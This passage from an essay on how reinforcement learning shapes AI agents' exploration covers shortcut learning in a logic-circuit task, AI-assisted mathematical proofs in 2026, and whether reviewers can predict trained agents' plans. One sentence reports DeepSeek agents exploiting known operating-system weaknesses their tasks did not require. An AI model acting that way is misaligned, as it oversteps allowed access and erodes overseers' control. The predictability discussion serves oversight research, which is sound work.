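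The test controls less well for the token limit and prompting. The starting model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit within the limit, so with more tokens it might also have solved many of the larger ones, one gate at a time. In that case, GRPO taught it a shorter way to solve circuits it could already solve given enough tokens. The initial fine-tuning had also shown it only single-gate steps and replaced the gates' usual names with unfamiliar symbols. Asking the starting model to combine steps, or showing it one combined step, would be a fairer baseline.

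The transfer results help distinguish a new combination from a new step. Training had required two of the shortcuts, and the model applied them correctly on all 42 circuits where they fit. It also correctly applied a third shortcut, which training had neither shown nor required, on 7 of 9 circuits. All three remove a part of the circuit that always has the same value. The model never used a fourth shortcut, based on a different principle, on the 11 circuits where it fit. The samples for the last two shortcuts are small, and the 95% confidence intervals are about 40% to 97% for the third and 0% to 28% for the fourth.

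The evidence is strong that the model combines steps in a new way under a tight token limit, and it extends to a closely related case. There is no evidence of a new step, because each shortcut merges removals that the model had already learned to make one at a time.

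## What limited exploration implies for novelty

The logic-circuit agent learned shortcuts that its starting model practically never used, but any circuit designer could have explained them. A strategy that is new to an agent may therefore already be known to people. Whether training can find strategies that nobody knows depends largely on what the trainer has to supply.

### What each remedy needs in advance

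The remedies in earlier sections need different things besides the base model.

| What the trainer needs | Remedies | What the agent can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A solution to the task, or a teacher that can solve it | Demonstrations, solution prefixes, hints, restarts along a known fix, distillation, reference points | Steps it would almost never try, but that someone already knows |
| Easier tasks that use the same skills | Curricula, mixtures of difficulties, shortened horizons | Longer combinations of steps it can already take |
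| Only a reliable checker | Larger groups, higher turn limits, branching, varied strategies, replay of successes | Anything it produces often enough by chance, known or not |

Demonstrations, hints and reference points come from known solutions, so they can't lead an agent directly to a result that nobody knows. A checker doesn't need a known solution. For example, Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, works just as well for theorems that nobody has proved. But a checker doesn't make a correct attempt more likely. If the model would write the proof once in a billion attempts, training with outcome rewards runs into the base model barrier that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe.

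Known solutions can contribute to discovery, although this argument, taken strictly, implies that they never do. AlphaGo trained on human games before it played the novel move 37 against Lee Sedol. Training on easier tasks can also help a model solve tasks harder than any it trained on. The *h1* model practiced on chains of at most five problems and then solved some chains of eight. Known solutions and easier tasks can each raise the success rate on an unsolved problem from negligible to occasional, and a checker can then identify the successes.

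Some open problems have built-in partial credit. When the goal is to beat a numerical record, a trainer can score every improvement without knowing the best possible value. The limits in the table therefore apply only to help with a single task, not to everything an agent can do after training. On an unsolved problem, though, one of the agent's own attempts must still include the final step.

### How AI systems found new mathematics in 2026

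AI systems settled several famous open problems in 2026, so limited exploration didn't rule out discovery. Training's contribution is harder to determine, because a system may have searched widely enough at the time of use to find a solution its model rarely produces, and that solution may combine methods already in the literature.

Suppose a trained model finds a certain proof once in 1,000 attempts on average. In 5,000 independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding it at least once. The proof alone doesn't show whether the success came mainly from training or from search, because that depends on how often the base model would have found it. If the base model's rate was already one in 1,000, the success came from search. If it was one in a million, the same search would have had only a 0.5% chance of finding the proof without training, so most of the improvement came from training.

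Erdős's unit distance conjecture is the best-studied example. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a carefully scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement has more than n^(1+o(1)) pairs, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero.

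OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company hadn't trained it specifically for mathematics, given it a program for searching through proof strategies, or aimed it at this problem. The problem was one of a collection of Erdős problems used for testing. Testing a model on many problems makes it more likely to solve at least one. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of 300 problems would solve at least one 95% of the time.

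*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced the mathematics in one shot and that people then used Codex to improve the writing. But a single response can contain a lot of search. Arul Shankar, a coauthor, writes that the model's chain of thought moved quickly through ideas from many areas, mostly looking for a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea. Training may have taught the model to search this way, which makes the contributions of training and search especially hard to separate here. OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation at the time of use. Running the same test on the base model would help show what training added.

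Most parts of the proof were already known. Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The proof replaces these with number fields, which are more complicated number systems. Algebraic number theorists already knew how to build infinite sequences of suitable fields, and Alon and colleagues trace another part of the argument to an idea of Ellenberg and Venkatesh. A computer-checked version in *Beyond the Library* (2026) assumes only two earlier results and proves the rest in 14,831 lines of Lean. The new idea was to let the degree of the field, a measure of its size, grow without limit while keeping the same small set of prime numbers.

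Will Sawin, another of the nine, explains that people could easily miss this because, with any single number field, the natural version of the construction gives the same growth rate as Erdős's grid. A mathematician who tried one field after another would see no improvement, much like an agent on a task with no partial credit. Jacob Tsimerman had tried and failed to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree. He had also thought of increasing the degree, but found the idea daunting because such attempts take a long time and often don't work out.

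Tim Gowers suggests a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. If an expert could reconstruct it in time t after a hint of k bits, its difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because the expert could also try all 2^k possible hints. By this measure, an idea that an agent has once in 1,000 rollouts is worth about 10 bits, since 2^10 = 1,024. Gowers thinks the unit distance proof needs only a fairly short series of hints, beginning with the advice to look for a counterexample. That one bit is worth more than it seems, because almost everyone believed the conjecture.

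The proof therefore looks more like a new combination of known steps than a new step. But the base model can still be very unlikely to use a published method at the right point, so this doesn't show how much training contributed.

Experiments that keep the model fixed better isolate the effect of search. In *Stellar Colosseum*, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) built a program in which a model proposes many strategies, looks for flaws in them, merges the useful parts and carries failed attempts into later rounds. On 300 theorems from computer science papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% on its own and 54.0% with this program. The model received no further training, so the gain came from how the program used it. With internet access disabled, the same combination arrived at the central architecture of OpenAI's unit distance proof after 15 rounds. The run came after OpenAI's announcement,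 so the researchers already knew that a counterexample existed. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite related work in which sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's probabilities matched or beat reinforcement learning.

Anthropic gave an unusually detailed account of a search in August 2026. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked a research version of its model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which states that the zeros that matter for the primes, in a function that describes the prime numbers, all lie on one line. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When prompted to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the known lower bound on the share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens.

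The result combines a recent line of papers with one from 2000. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* follows one of the copies for three and a half hours. The copy found that the route in its instructions didn't work, then used the same mathematical object in a way the instructions hadn't suggested. It did this during use, with no further training.

For the Navier–Stokes problem, the contributions of a better model and a very large search are much harder to separate. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. Conover's *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put thousands of agents on the question. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title as OpenAI's, quotes the company as saying that the agents finished about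 88 hours after the first ones started. OpenAI also cites a "step change" in its internal model as a reason for the attempt.

It is also unclear whether the model trained on a mathematician's unpublished drafts. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on a related proof, had entered drafts into OpenAI's Codex throughout the project. He asked whether the model had trained on them and, according to Willison, got no answer. Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI couldn't rule out that de-identified usage data had helped improve its models, but that there is no evidence that the private work was used to train the model behind the proof. This matters for novelty because a model that learned an approach from unpublished drafts didn't have to discover it.

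In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Starting from the simpler setting worked much like a curriculum, except that a person supplied it during use rather than training. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and it is too long and rough to say yet whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Experts have already worked through an AI proof of a weaker statement, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports.

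To show that training produced a new strategy, a developer would have to run the base model with the same search and confirm that it doesn't find the strategy. Without that comparison, a new theorem shows only what a trained model, its search and any human guidance can do together.

### Two readings on predictability

How far training moves an agent from its base model also affects how well people can predict its behavior. On one reading, agents stay close to familiar behavior. Yue and colleagues concluded in 2025 that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, and Zhai and colleagues found in 2026 that their search agent had reweighted strategies its base model already used. These findings suggest that sampling the base model many times before training can show which behaviors a reward might strengthen, though neither paper is about predictability. Gowers's view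 that AI has an advantage on certain styles of problem also fits this reading.

On the other reading, familiar steps can form plans that nobody expects. If an agent can choose among 20 familiar actions at each of 50 steps, there are about 10^65 possible sequences, so knowing the available actions is little help in predicting the plan. The DeepSeek agents described earlier exploited publicly known weaknesses in the operating system, even though their tasks didn't require it.

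Recent statements about mathematics lend this reading some support. Shankar writes that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, described the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign that people had named in advance for dangerously advanced AI. Williams says this ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. Gowers doesn't expect the current limits to last, and bets that AI will soon solve many problems that can't easily be dismissed as having been easier than people thought.

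The scale of training also supports the second reading. If the base model does something once in a million rollouts, a sample of 1,000 rollouts has a 0.1% chance of showing it. A run with 5.3 million attempts, such as that of DeepSeek-R1-Zero (the version of DeepSeek-R1 trained with reinforcement learning alone), would produce it about five times, assuming that every task gave it an opportunity. Training would strengthen the behavior if it earned reward. Rollouts that need less compute and larger collections of environments widen the gap between what the model tries in training and what reviewers have seen. Curricula widen it further by making individual steps more reliable, which makes long combinations of them more common.

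An agent's individual steps may be easy to anticipate even when its plans are not, so both readings can be right. A developer could test how predictable the plans are by having reviewers read a large sample of the base model's rollouts and list the plans they expect training to favor. After training, other reviewers would check how many of the agent's plans are on the list.

Frequent plans missing from the list would count against the first reading, especially if the base model almost never produced them when restarted from the same saved states and no teacher or hint had supplied them. The second reading would lose support if the list still covered nearly every plan after large increases in task length, environment variety and the number of rollouts. Reviewers would need to read many rollouts to establish that the list covers nearly every plan. If they read 300 and found no unlisted plan,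 the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 unlisted plans in a million uses.
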